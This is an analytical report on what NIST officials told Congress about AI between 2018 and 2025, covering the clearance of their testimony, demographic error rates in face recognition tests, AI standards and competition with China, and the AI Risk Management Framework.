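# What NIST leaders told Congress about AI, 2018 to 2025

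## NIST, its witnesses and the record of their testimony

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, is the United States government's measurement and standards agency. Its staff calibrate instruments, supply reference materials, test technologies and write technical guidance. Since the late 2010s, some of its leaders have also testified to Congress about artificial intelligence. Committees asked them at first mostly about face recognition, and later about managing the risks of AI and paying for that work.

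The most important testimony for this report came from NIST directors Walter Copan and Laurie Locascio; Charles Romine, who ran NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL); and Elham Tabassi, who led the laboratory's AI program. How much weight to give their testimony depends partly on its form, because officials elsewhere in the government may edit a written statement before Congress sees it.

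### An agency that measures

Congress founded NIST in 1901, when American industry lagged behind other countries in measurement. *NIST’s Alignment with Administration Priorities* (Szakal and Sunder, 2025) begins its account of the agency's origins with the constitutional clause that lets Congress "fix the standard of weights and measures". Much of NIST's work still involves measurement standards. *NIST Strategy Overview* (Szakal, 2026) reports nearly 600 calibration services and over 1,100 standard reference materials, which are samples of known composition that laboratories use to check their instruments. Public datasets can be used to check software in a similar way. One of the best known in machine learning is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that developers around the world have used to train and test AI systems.

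NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot license an AI system, fine a company or order a developer to hand over a model. Developers voluntarily submit their algorithms to its Face Recognition Vendor Test, and NIST publishes the error rates. Organizations also choose whether to follow the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), its January 2023 guidance on AI risks. At a hearing in May 2023, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, told Locascio she worried that voluntary guardrails would be "too little too late", according to the committee's printed record, *An Overview of the Budget Proposal* (2024). She accepted that a non-regulatory agency could discuss the matter only to a limited extent, but she wanted NIST's technical expertise for the policy debate.

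NIST's work can still gain force when others adopt it. Early in her career, Tabassi was the principal architect of a NIST tool for measuring the quality of fingerprint images. TIME reported that it became an international standard and that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security used it. Regulators also rely on NIST for measurements that their rules need. Locascio told Lofgren, for example, that NIST was working on standards for measuring PFAS, a family of persistent industrial chemicals. Since 2022, NIST has also had a kind of leverage that it lacks for its AI guidance. The CHIPS and Science Act gave the Commerce Department $50 billion for the semiconductor industry, and the office that distributes the money, which is housed at NIST, can attach conditions to grants.

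ITL is one of several research laboratories within NIST. Romine (2020), in *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*, described its purpose as cultivating trust in information technology and metrology, the science of measurement, "through measurements, standards and testing". ITL handles computer security and the face recognition tests, and it did most of NIST's early work on AI. The government announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and housed it at NIST with its own leadership.

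### The four witnesses

Copan, a chemist with a background in technology transfer, directed NIST from October 2017 to January 2021. The director is also Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, a political post that the President fills with the Senate's consent. Copan later became vice president for research and technology transfer at the Colorado School of Mines. After he left NIST, James Olthoff, a career official, carried out the director's duties for more than a year.

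Locascio became director of NIST in April 2022. She had previously worked there for 31 years, starting as a research biomedical engineer and rising to lead its material measurement laboratory, before she left to run research at the University of Maryland. She served as director until the end of 2024, then became president of the American National Standards Institute, the private organization that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States.

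Romine and Tabassi were career officials. Romine was director of ITL at each of his hearings discussed here, which took place from 2017 to 2022. He was later promoted to associate director for laboratory programs, overseeing NIST's laboratories.

Tabassi, an electrical engineer, joined NIST in 1999 and worked on machine learning and computer vision for biometrics. She was ITL's chief of staff when she testified in September 2022 and its associate director for emerging technologies when she testified in October 2023, but she never headed the laboratory. According to TIME, she proposed that NIST's program on trustworthy AI move from principles to practice, and she then led the writing of the AI RMF. In February 2024 she became chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute.

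Rank affected what each witness could usefully tell a committee. Directors answer for the whole agency, so they had to divide their time between AI and subjects such as quantum physics, semiconductor grants and building repairs. In January 2020, Copan had five minutes to cover AI and four other fields. Most of the technical detail on AI therefore comes from Romine and Tabassi, while the directors answered questions about priorities and budgets.

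### Whose words they are

Before a hearing, the agency sends the committee a written statement. The witness summarizes it aloud, usually in about five minutes, and then takes questions. Members may later send written questions, known as questions for the record, and the replies go into an appendix. In the printed record of Locascio's 2023 hearing, the written statement fills about thirteen pages and the discussion about forty. The full record can be slow to appear. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Industries of the Future* (2023), which contains Copan's testimony of January 2020 and his replies to five senators, came out three years after the hearing.

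The written statement is the least personal of these. The Department of Commerce's *Legislative Activities* (1963), an order still posted among its directives, sends requests to testify on anything except appropriations to the General Counsel's office. The witness or another member of staff then drafts the statement, guided by existing department reports and statements of administration policy, and the General Counsel's office arranges the review. The department now has a legislative division that handles testimony and questions for the record, and steers both through clearance inside the department and at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the President's budget.

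The older of OMB's two sets of rules, *Circular No. A-19* (1979), applies to legislation. An agency must submit written testimony on a pending bill to OMB before sending it outside the executive branch, and should allow at least five working days for review. OMB then consults other interested agencies and returns its advice. Formally, an agency may keep a view that conflicts with this advice if it first reconsiders and then reports the advice in full. More recent instructions leave agencies less room to disagree. In 2017, OMB said the administration should aim to speak "with one voice" on legislation. In *Legislative Coordination and Clearance*, Fairweather (2021) told agencies that OMB would resolve any issues and ensure that testimony matched administration policy and the President's budget. Vought (2025) repeated this almost word for word under the next President, in a document of the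 same title. Clearance is thus standing practice under both parties, but it leaves few traces because agencies usually omit OMB's advice from the testimony they deliver.

The second set of rules, OMB's *Communications with the Congress and the Public and Clearance Requirements* (2025), requires clearance of budget-related testimony and of written answers for the record, again with five working days' notice.

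Neither set of rules covers every statement an official might make. Locascio's two appearances, both on budget requests, fell under the budget rules. Copan's appearance in March 2020 concerned the reauthorization of NIST, a legislative matter. Romine mostly testified at oversight hearings on face recognition, and a statement that took no position on a bill and asked for no money could in principle fall outside both sets. However, the Commerce Department makes no such exception in describing its own procedure. The department probably cleared all of these statements, and OMB probably cleared at least those that touched on bills or budgets.

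The statements read like the work of an institution. The passage on AI in *Reauthorization of the National Institute of Standards and Technology* (Copan, 2020) is nearly identical to the one Copan had submitted to the Senate two months before. A few time references were updated: a robotics competition that NIST was going to launch "later this month" became one that it had recently launched. A claim that appears in both statements therefore counts as one claim that was approved twice.

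Oral answers are harder to control than prepared statements. In its budget rules, OMB tells witnesses to give "frank and complete answers to all questions" but not to disclose how much their agency had asked OMB for. They also must not volunteer personal opinions that conflict with the President's program or budget request, though a member can still ask for them. OMB's *Communications with Congress and the Public and Clearance Requirements* (2000) already contained the rule on personal opinions, so that rule applied to all four witnesses when they discussed money. In 2023 Frank Lucas, the committee's chairman, asked Locascio whether the department had sought an independent analysis of paying for childcare out of semiconductor grants. She replied, "No, we have not," an answer unlikely to appear in a prepared statement.

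Members of Congress know about these limits. Nextgov's *NIST Works on the Industries of the Future* (2020) reported that the President had proposed $738 million for NIST for fiscal year 2021, down from more than $1 billion the year before. In *Reauthorization of the National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2020), the opening statement at Copan's hearing that March, Johnson sympathized with heads of science agencies who had to "defend indefensible budgets" and said that the hearing was not meant to dissect the request. A director's support for a budget figure is therefore weak evidence that he or she thinks it sufficient, and an admission that cuts against the administration's interest is stronger evidence of the director's views.

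Replies to questions for the record are also the agency's. After Romine's hearing in June 2019, a member asked whether a coming report on face recognition would examine accuracy for combinations of traits, such as race together with sex. NIST's *Questions for Charles H. Romine* (2019) gives the answer ("Yes, it will") under the heading "NIST Response", although the questions were addressed to Romine by name. Such replies are a good source for technical facts because staff have time to check them, but they are a poor guide to what the witness personally believed. OMB requires witnesses to send any written answer that involves an opinion on programs or funding through the head of the agency.

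Clearance makes testimony consistent but does not ensure that it is accurate. The Congressional Research Service's *Voluntary Testimony by Executive Branch Officials* (2019) cautions that an official's willingness to appear does not ensure that the testimony will be "candid, complete, or correct". Readers have to check the testimony against test data, budgets and later events.

### The hearings

The table lists the main hearings at which the four spoke about AI, including face recognition. The first took place in 2017, before the period this report covers, and dealt mainly with the FBI. Biometric Update's *Committee reviews U.S. law enforcement’s use of facial recognition technology* names Romine among six witnesses.

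| Date | Committee | Witness | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 22, 2017 | House Oversight | Romine | Police and FBI use of face recognition |
| June 4, 2019 | House Oversight | Romine | Government use of face recognition |
| July 10, 2019 | House Homeland Security | Romine | Biometrics at the Department of Homeland Security |
| January 15, 2020 | House Oversight | Romine | Commercial face recognition |
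| January 15, 2020 | Senate Commerce | Copan | "Industries of the Future", with AI as one of five fields |
| February 6, 2020 | House Homeland Security | Romine | Face recognition at the Department of Homeland Security |
| March 11, 2020 | House Science, research subcommittee | Copan | Reauthorization of NIST, including its AI work |
| June 29, 2022 | House Science, oversight subcommittee | Romine | Biometrics and privacy |
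| September 29, 2022 | House Science, research subcommittee | Tabassi | Trustworthy AI and its risks |
| May 10, 2023 | House Science | Locascio | Budget request for fiscal year 2024 |
| October 18, 2023 | House Science, research subcommittee | Tabassi | Managing the risks of AI |
| May 22, 2024 | House Science | Locascio | Budget request for fiscal year 2025 |

On January 15, 2020, Romine testified to House Oversight about face recognition while Copan was before the Senate. Copan told the senators that NIST was studying how to make AI trustworthy and explainable, using it in its own research, and helping to develop standards for it. His written statement also cited NIST's December 2019 report on demographic differences in face recognition, which contained the finding the House committee focused on most. He did not mention the report in his spoken opening.

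The House Science Committee or one of its subcommittees held every hearing in the table from March 2020 on. The committee writes the laws that govern NIST, and its members asked more about the agency's own programs than the oversight and homeland security committees had. Those committees had mainly wanted an expert on technology that other agencies were using.

Locascio's May 2024 hearing is the last in the table. Axios (2025) reported in February that Craig Burkhardt was acting director and that the President had not yet nominated a successor to Locascio. Burkhardt was still acting director in June, when he presented Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*. A search found no 2025 testimony on AI by an acting director of NIST or a head of ITL.

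## Charles Romine on the accuracy and bias of face recognition

Romine testified to House committees about face recognition four times between June 2019 and February 2020. Members mostly wanted to know how accurate the technology was, and whether it made more mistakes with women and people with darker skin. NIST published its report on such differences in December 2019, between the second and third hearings, so his later answers rest on better evidence than his earlier ones. All of his answers need careful reading, because "accuracy" can refer to false negatives or to false positives, and an algorithm can do very well on one and badly on the other.

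### How NIST tests an algorithm

Developers can submit an algorithm to the FRVT at any time. NIST runs it as a black box, without examining its code or training. Most of the test photographs come from the FBI. NIST keeps them from developers and stores them in a locked room, on servers with no internet connection. Romine, who ran the laboratory, said in July 2019 that he could not enter the room without an escort, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *About Face* (2020).

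An algorithm converts each photograph into a list of numbers that encodes information about the person's identity. It then compares two such lists and produces a similarity score. Whoever operates the system chooses a threshold, and the system declares a match when the score reaches it. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, define the error rates for one-to-one matching at a threshold T in this way:

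- False match rate (false positives) = pairs of different people that score T or higher ÷ all pairs of different people
- False non-match rate (false negatives) = pairs of the same person that score below T ÷ all pairs of the same person

NIST tests one-to-many matching with some searches for people who are in the database and others for people who are not. A false negative is a search that fails to return the right person. A false positive is a search that returns someone when the person searched for is not in the database.

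Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives. Which error matters more depends on the use. Someone whose phone fails to recognize them can try again, but a false positive lets a stranger unlock it. In a search for passport fraud, a false positive can lead to a false accusation.

Most operators apply one threshold to everybody, so differences between groups lead to unequal treatment. Suppose that at a fixed threshold, one in 10,000 comparisons between different people in group A produces a false match, and that the rate in group B is ten times as high. Over a million such comparisons in each group, the system would produce 100 false matches in group A and 1,000 in group B. The operator could raise the threshold until group B also had only 100. But some pairs of images of the same person in both groups would then fall below it, and the system would turn away more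 people who were who they claimed to be.

According to Grother and colleagues, many academic studies miss this problem because they compare false negatives at a fixed false positive rate instead of at a fixed threshold, which hides any difference in false positives.

### What "99.7 percent" meant

In June 2019, Romine said the best algorithms were "in the 99 to 99.7 category". Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, asked which type of error he meant. Romine said he believed it was false negatives but would have to check, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019).

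His written statement in July supports that reading. It covered NIST's 2018 test of 127 one-to-many algorithms on 26 million mugshots of 12 million people. The most accurate algorithms failed in about a quarter of 1 percent of searches, mostly when the person had a facial injury or the photographs were taken many years apart. The 99.7 percent figure was therefore roughly the rate at which the best algorithms found a person who was in the database, given good photographs. It did not measure how often they would pick out the wrong person. It also applied only to the best algorithms, and Romine told the June hearing that some others were about 60 times less accurate.

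Members often worried instead about false positives, which even a low false negative rate does not rule out. Bennie Thompson, the Democrat who chaired the Homeland Security Committee, opened the July hearing by citing a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU had used Amazon's Rekognition software to search 25,000 arrest photographs for every current member of Congress. The software wrongly matched 28 of them, and nearly 40 percent of the false matches were people of color. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat and one of the 28, had said in June that the ACLU ran the search at an 80 percent confidence level, which he described as Amazon's default. A stricter setting would have produced fewer false matches. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (2020) lists the ACLU's report as submitted by Gomez for the January 2020 hearing.

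In July, Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, asked how accurate face recognition was. Romine mentioned false negatives and one-to-many matching before he gave the figure, but McCaul took it as accuracy in general and called it "pretty good". Romine replied that that was for policymakers to judge, though "it is a high number for me". John Katko, a New York Republican, then suggested that the figure probably did not hold for some groups, such as darker-skinned women, and Romine agreed.

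Romine was cautious about the size of the differences in accuracy between demographic groups, since NIST had not finished its analysis. When Thompson pressed him on whether the data showed that women and dark-skinned people were misidentified more often, he first spoke of "demographic effects" by age, race and sex, and then said yes. He told Katko that NIST was unlikely ever to find identical performance for every group, but he expected the differences to shrink as the algorithms improved.

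Another question was whether the test data represented the population. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had told the Oversight Committee in May 2019 that one prominent NIST dataset was 75 percent male and 80 percent lighter-skinned. Romine acknowledged in June that NIST's images as a whole did not represent the population, but he said NIST had enough of them to measure differences by race, age and sex statistically. That answer is reasonable for groups with many photographs but weaker for groups that the records do not identify. When Gomez asked about transgender people, Romine said that NIST had done no such analysis and that he was not sure how it could obtain the data.

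### The December 2019 study

Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four government collections: U.S. mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and photographs of travelers entering the country. Only the mugshot data included race. For the other collections, the team used country of birth and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where birthplace might reasonably stand in for race.

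Their main finding was that groups differed far more in false positives than in false negatives.

| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Typical difference between groups | 10 to more than 100 times | Usually less than 3 times |
| US mugshots | Highest for American Indians; also raised for African Americans and Asians | Higher for Asians and American Indians; lowest for Black people |
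| Country of birth | Highest for West Africa, East Africa and East Asia; lowest for Eastern Europe | Generally higher for Africa and the Caribbean in border photographs |
| Sex | 2 to 5 times higher for women in one-to-one matching | Often higher for women, with many exceptions |
| Age | Higher for children and the elderly | Often higher for younger people, with many exceptions |

Black people had the lowest false negative rate in mugshots but an elevated false positive rate. Someone who looked only at false negatives could have concluded that the algorithms worked best for Black people. The team warned that the low false negative rate might have nothing to do with race, since the time between photographs also affects that rate.

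The pattern varied by developer. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. Grother and colleagues used the developer's location as a rough guide to whose faces were in the training data, which suggests that more varied data could reduce the differences. They did not test this explanation or try to establish causes.

The most important exceptions were in one-to-many matching. Differences in one-to-one matching usually appeared there too, but the team could not detect any difference in false positives for some highly accurate algorithms. One came from the French company Idemia. Another, NEC-3 from the Japanese company NEC, was on many measures the most accurate NIST had evaluated. Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks had also submitted algorithms with stable false positive rates.

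Romine's prediction in July was therefore only partly right. The more accurate algorithms did have smaller differences in false negatives, because they made so few of those errors. But differences in false positives remained large in many algorithms, even with high-quality photographs. NIST's own tests may be part of the reason. Grother and colleagues wrote that the tests had mainly given developers an incentive to reduce false negatives overall, and that NIST planned to start reporting results in a way that would push developers toward equal false positive rates.

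In the study, Grother and colleagues also corrected critics of face recognition who often cited two MIT studies that found high error rates for Black women. The MIT studies tested software that guesses a person's sex from a single photograph, which is a different task from deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Grother and colleagues still considered the MIT studies a useful warning that a person's demographic group can have a large effect on how software handles their face.

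IAPP's *Lawmakers (continue to) grapple with how to regulate facial recognition*, on the January 2020 hearing, reported that accuracy varied between algorithms by factors of "10 to beyond 100 times". That range actually describes how much false positive rates differ between groups of people.

All these figures describe prototypes from 2019, so they are a poor guide to products on sale now. NIST has since divided the FRVT into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation, which covers tasks such as estimating age. The recognition tests still include error rates by demographic group for individual algorithms. In 2019, Grother and colleagues declined to average across algorithms because an agency normally uses only one and needs to know how it performs.

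### The argument over the border

In February 2020, Romine told the Homeland Security Committee that the best algorithms showed no statistically significant bias. The study behind this statement supports it only for false positives in one-to-many matching, and only for Idemia, NEC-3 and a few others. Its detailed one-to-many results by race and sex came from US mugshots, and Grother and colleagues reported no similar exception for one-to-one matching. A test can miss a real difference, so Romine could still consistently hold that identical performance for every group was unlikely, even though his February statement sounds like a reversal of what he had said in July.

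The distinction mattered to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that checks travelers entering and leaving the country. Its Traveler Verification Service compares a new photograph with a gallery that CBP assembles beforehand from passports, visas and earlier arrivals. This is one-to-many matching, which had the best results. NEC, one of the best developers, supplied the camera and algorithm the system used, an official of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had told the June 2019 hearing. TSA was testing the system with CBP at airport checkpoints.

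CBP found NIST's results reassuring, and its witness, John Wagner, added evidence from the border. The Sociable's *‘We’re not seeing false positives’* (2020) quotes him as saying, "We are not seeing false positives." According to SC Magazine's *Facial recognition tech questioned, defended at House committee hearing*, he said the system had processed 42.7 million people and caught 252 impostors carrying someone else's documents. VentureBeat's *U.S. Homeland Security has used facial recognition on over 43.7 million people* puts the number of people processed a million higher.

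Wagner's numbers show that the system caught some impostors, but they are weak evidence about false positives. CBP caught roughly one impostor for every 170,000 people. If the system had wrongly accepted one impostor in ten, only about 28 people would have got through, and none of them would have had any reason to report the mistake. So few cases would also be of little use for comparing error rates between groups. Staff might well notice if the system matched an honest traveler to another passenger's name, so the absence of such reports is some evidence, though much weaker than a test in which the examiners know the right answer to every comparison.

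Members doubted that laboratory tests of an algorithm were enough to show how a deployed system performed. Thompson accepted that face recognition had value for homeland security but was deeply concerned about bias by race, sex and age, according to Identity Week's *Homeland Security hearing on DHS face recognition use transcript*, which reprints a consultancy's memo on the hearing.

Romine had already conceded much of the doubters' point in June 2019. Katie Hill, a California Democrat, noted that about 25,000 passengers a week passed through the Atlanta terminal where TSA was trying out the technology. Even a 99 percent accurate system, she said, would misidentify hundreds of them. She asked Romine how TSA should measure accuracy for American citizens. "We are not expert in testing full systems," he answered. He said NIST tested algorithms, and the whole system was "a little bit outside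 my purview".

A full system includes the camera, the lighting, the threshold, the gallery and the staff who act on the result. Grother and colleagues did not study the effect of cameras, and they described the algorithms they tested as prototypes that were not necessarily available as finished products, so a good result for NEC-3 did not necessarily apply to whatever version CBP was running. In their border photographs, which fell short of the usual quality standards, false negatives were generally more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. They advised system owners to measure the accuracy of their own algorithm on their own images.

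The members had the stronger argument on this point, because NIST's results gave CBP good grounds for choosing a particular developer but could not show that its system treated travelers equally. CBP had acknowledged the need for a separate check. In July 2019, Wagner said that CBP's internal review had found no significant error rates linked to any demographic group, and that CBP had asked NIST to examine the data. Romine said NIST was also helping CBP choose a threshold.

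Kimberly Del Greco, an FBI official, told the June 2019 hearing that the bureau's face recognition search returned between two and 50 candidates as leads for investigators and never declared a match. When a system always returns a fixed number of candidates, every search for someone outside the database produces false positives, so differences between groups in the algorithm's false positive rate become irrelevant, Grother and colleagues point out. The outcome then depends on how well a person reviews the candidates, and Grother and colleagues cited evidence that people's ability to do this is poor or varies widely. Romine was more hopeful about combining people and algorithms. NIST had found that a human and an algorithm together did substantially better than either alone, while pairing two humans or two algorithms brought little improvement.

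### What Romine would not judge

Romine consistently refused to say whether the government should use face recognition. In June 2019, Rashida Tlaib, a Democrat from Detroit, asked him whether real-time face recognition was ready for law enforcement. Detroit police had added it to a network of live cameras, and she cited a 2017 NIST report in which accuracy on video fell as low as 60 percent. "That is a judgment that NIST is not prepared to make," Romine said. When she asked about the data, he answered that accuracy depended heavily on image quality and blurred faces or faces at an angle were much harder to match.

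He gave others similar answers, saying that NIST did not recommend particular algorithms to the police or raise "red flags" with agencies about the systems they used. When Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, asked what NIST was doing to make sure that no group suffered from lower accuracy, Romine said the best it could do was publish the data, since it had no regulatory authority.

This restraint protected NIST's standing with developers and agencies, but it meant Romine did not say outright that some uses were unsound on technical grounds alone. He was well placed to say so, since he knew that image quality could ruin accuracy. He came close in his exchange with Tlaib but left her to draw the conclusion. Grother and colleagues noted that nobody had formally specified how large a difference between groups was tolerable in any biometric application. Without such a limit, NIST had no standard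 by which to fail an algorithm, even if it measured a hundredfold difference.

Romine was also careful about funding. Brenda Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat who had a role in funding NIST, asked whether the agency had enough money to remain the "standard bearer" for face recognition. Romine said its resources were sufficient for the existing program. When she pressed him to be honest, he said it was awkward for a federal official to discuss funding before Congress, and added that "any research organization can do more with more".

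Romine's 2019 testimony on privacy dealt mainly with NIST's own images. He said NIST had never had a breach of that data. He believed the images were not linked to identifying information, but promised to double-check. Thompson asked whether NIST had examined how the Department of Homeland Security managed the data it collected, or whether CBP had exceeded its authority by photographing American citizens. Romine said NIST had examined neither, and that the question of authority was outside its mission.

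Privacy became the main subject at his June 2022 hearing. By then, NIST had general guidance as well as test results. Its Privacy Framework, published in January 2020, is a voluntary guide to managing the risks that arise when organizations collect and use personal data, including images of faces.

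## AI standards and the Risk Management Framework

NIST's guidance on AI risk grew out of its work on technical standards, which Copan described to both houses of Congress in early 2020. He presented standards mainly as a way to help American industry. Companies and governments wanted reasons to trust AI systems before adopting them, and NIST's tools and standards could provide those reasons. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that the result would be "an expanded commercial marketplace". Congress then ordered a broader framework for handling the risks of any AI system. By 2023, members were asking whether voluntary guidance could keep up with the technology.

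### Copan on standards

In her written statement to the House Science Committee in May 2023, Locascio described standards of this kind as written agreements between producers or users about a product's performance, compatibility or safety. An AI standard might define "bias", set out a method for measuring it, or list the records a developer should keep. These standards are voluntary at first, but NIST explained in a written answer to Senator Jerry Moran that businesses could put them into contracts and regulators could use them to support their rules.

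The policy behind Copan's testimony dated from February 2019, when President Trump launched the American AI Initiative with Executive Order 13859. The order directed NIST to plan the government's part in developing AI standards. In the plan, published that August, NIST named nine areas that needed standards, including safety, metrics and risk management, and urged the government to take part in developing them consistently and for the long term. In October 2019 an interagency committee appointed a NIST employee to coordinate federal work on AI standards, a post that Tabassi held when she testified in 2023.

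Much of the international work on AI standards takes place in SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Experts from the member countries draft a text, the countries comment on it, and each participating country casts one vote. The United States has to settle its own position beforehand, which it does in an advisory group where NIST works with other agencies, academics and companies such as Google, Intel, Microsoft and Oracle. Twelve NIST experts were taking part in SC 42 in early 2020, and NIST led its work on big data.

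Copan wanted the country to have "a strong, persuasive, and consistent voice" in these bodies. *Walter Copan Talks NIST's AI, Quantum Computing Work at House Subcommittee Hearing* (Edwards, 2020) quotes him as wanting the United States to "lead the world" in trustworthy and ethical uses of AI. But he gave little evidence of leadership. His written statement to the House listed experts, committees and topics, but no AI standard that American participation had improved.

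Standards also offered little help with urgent problems. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, feared that a convincing fake video could set off an international incident before anyone proved it was fake. Copan mentioned NIST's research on detecting fakes early and said the agency's role was to provide tools, standards and data for discussions between governments.

### Locascio on competition with China

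By May 2023, the argument for standards had become more openly political. Bill Posey, a Florida Republican, asked Locascio about the dangers of letting the Chinese Communist Party get ahead on AI standards. She called the question of who would lead in writing them "truly existential", according to the House Science Committee's record. She was worried about autocratic governments building their values into standards used worldwide, not about human extinction.

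The evidence she gave for this was mixed. China had announced its ambitions in a strategy called China Standards 2035 and now sent more participants than the United States to many standards bodies, but the United States still held more leadership positions. When Posey asked whether NIST tracked standards that began in China and then gained global adoption, she said, "We do not track that." NIST could count participants, but without such tracking it had no systematic way to show how much China had changed the standards themselves. The "existential" claim was therefore a forecast, and NIST was not collecting the data that would best test it.

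Locascio also told Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, that China led in 37 of 44 important technologies, citing the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The institute compared countries by their share of highly cited research, which is a poor measure of influence over standards.

Locascio wanted China to keep taking part in international standards bodies. She told Posey that as long as Chinese experts negotiated there, China's standards would not become barriers to trade. She was more worried that China might withdraw and adopt mostly its own standards, splitting the world into separate technical systems. The week before, the Biden administration had released a national standards strategy and put NIST in charge of carrying it out. She said the strategy aimed to keep the standards process open and fair. She also wanted more Americans to take part. Small companies often struggle to do so,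 and NIST planned a center that would train people to participate.

### How the framework works

In a written answer to Cantwell after the January 2020 hearing, NIST mentioned a series of workshops that would develop "a risk management approach" to AI. The U.S. Congress' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) dates from March 12, 2020, the day after Copan's House hearing. Its sponsors included Eddie Bernice Johnson, who chaired the House Science Committee, and Lucas, the committee's senior Republican. Congress passed a version of the bill as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which required NIST to develop a voluntary risk management framework within two years. NIST asked for public comments, held workshops and circulated drafts before it published version 1.0 of the AI RMF in January 2023.

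In the framework, NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. A rare error can therefore matter more than a common one. The guidance has four parts, which NIST calls functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks, how much risk is acceptable, and how staff should raise problems.
- **Map:** work out what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect.
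- **Measure:** test the system for the risks found in mapping, and keep track of them.
- **Manage:** rank the risks and act on them, if necessary by not using the system.

Suppose a company buys software that scores job applications and recommends the highest scorers for interviews. Under the govern function, managers put one person in charge of the tool, with authority to switch it off, and set up a way for rejected applicants to ask for a human review.

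During mapping, the staff learn that the developer trained the software on the company's past hiring decisions. Most of the people the company hired were men with unbroken careers, so the software may give low scores to people who took time off to raise children.

To measure this risk, the staff run the software on applications from 200 men and 200 women with similar qualifications. It recommends 30 percent of the men and 15 percent of the women, so the women's rate is half the men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below four-fifths as a rough warning sign of discrimination.

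The company then has to manage the problem. It could ask the developer to stop the software from penalizing career breaks and run the test again, have recruiters read every application themselves, or abandon the tool. If it keeps the software, it should repeat the test whenever the developer updates it.

The four-fifths ratio comes from employment guidelines. NIST set no pass mark of its own in the framework or in its face recognition tests. Under the framework, each company decides how large a difference it will accept, so two companies could both follow the process and make opposite decisions about the same tool. This flexibility lets a bank and a hospital use the same guidance, but it also makes a company's claim to follow the AI RMF weak evidence that its systems are safe or fair.

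NIST also lists the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, which indicate what an organization should look for. Applied to the hiring tool, they lead to questions like these:

| Characteristic | Question about the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Do people with high scores turn out to be good at the job? |
| Safe | Could it recommend an unqualified person for dangerous work? |
| Secure and resilient | Can applicants raise their scores by hiding text in a résumé? |
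| Accountable and transparent | Do applicants know that software scored them, and who answers for its mistakes? |
| Explainable and interpretable | Can the developer show how the software reached a score, and does the recruiter know what the score means? |
| Privacy-enhanced | Does it collect personal details that it does not need? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Do equally qualified people from different groups have similar chances? |

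These aims can conflict. The company cannot compare men's and women's chances without knowing each applicant's sex, which it might otherwise choose not to collect.

### Tabassi on risks that accuracy scores miss

Tabassi testified in September 2022, while the framework was still a draft, and again in October 2023, nine months after NIST published it. By the second hearing, NIST's account of bias had changed. When Cantwell asked in 2020 how to keep AI from harming disadvantaged groups, NIST proposed mostly technical measures, including balancing the training data, making the system's decisions explainable, and using mathematical methods to detect bias. Tabassi argued in her 2023 written statement, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, that efforts to reduce bias still focused on data and algorithms and overlooked other important sources of bias.

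She divided bias into three kinds. Computational bias comes from things like unrepresentative data, systemic bias from the practices of institutions and society, and human bias from how people interpret a system's output. All three can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. In the hiring example, the company's history of choosing men is systemic bias. A recruiter who trusts a score so much that they don't read the application adds human bias, which correcting the software alone would not remove.

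This is why Tabassi called AI systems "socio-technical," meaning that people and organizations affect how they work as much as code does. It is also why she thought accuracy alone did not justify using a system. An organization has to weigh accuracy against the harm that errors could do, and should tolerate fewer errors as the possible harm grows. An error rate that is acceptable in film recommendations might be unacceptable in hiring.

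Her argument is sound, but it makes NIST's job much harder. The agency can test an algorithm in isolation, as it does with face recognition, but it cannot test a recruiter's habits that way. Tabassi wrote that every characteristic of trustworthy AI needed its own set of measurements, and that NIST's efforts were "only a small" portion of the research required. Fairness was especially difficult because ideas of it differ between cultures and between uses, and researchers had studied it less than safety or security.

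Tabassi announced new evaluations that would measure more than accuracy. NIST would begin by asking outsiders what harm a particular technology could do in a particular setting. It would then define data and testing methods that developers could use to look for that harm before releasing a system. She gave no date for the first results. NIST already had Dioptra, a free software testbed for trying out attacks on machine learning systems and defenses against them. In the coming months, it would also add a tracker of AI standards and a selection of public datasets to its online resource center.

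### Locascio's answers on the framework

Locascio testified in May 2023, less than four months after NIST published the AI RMF. Lucas asked how the framework related to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the White House science office had issued in October 2022. He and James Comer, another Republican chairman, had written to the White House in January about discrepancies between the two documents. Locascio said that NIST had discussed compatibility with the science office throughout and had published a table matching the two documents. She said the AI RMF was "a very different document" because it dealt with measurements, standards and ways to manage risk. Lucas had also asked whether she had raised concerns about the inconsistencies, but she did not answer.

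Locascio said NIST would apply the existing framework to generative AI instead of writing a separate one. She told Jennifer McClellan, a Virginia Democrat, that a public working group would contribute, with money from the fiscal year 2024 budget. NIST started the group in June 2023, before that fiscal year began. By October it had about 1,000 participants, according to Tabassi, and was helping to write guidance on testing models before release, tracing the origin of digital content, disclosing incidents and governing generative systems. NIST published the resulting guide, called a profile, in July 2024.

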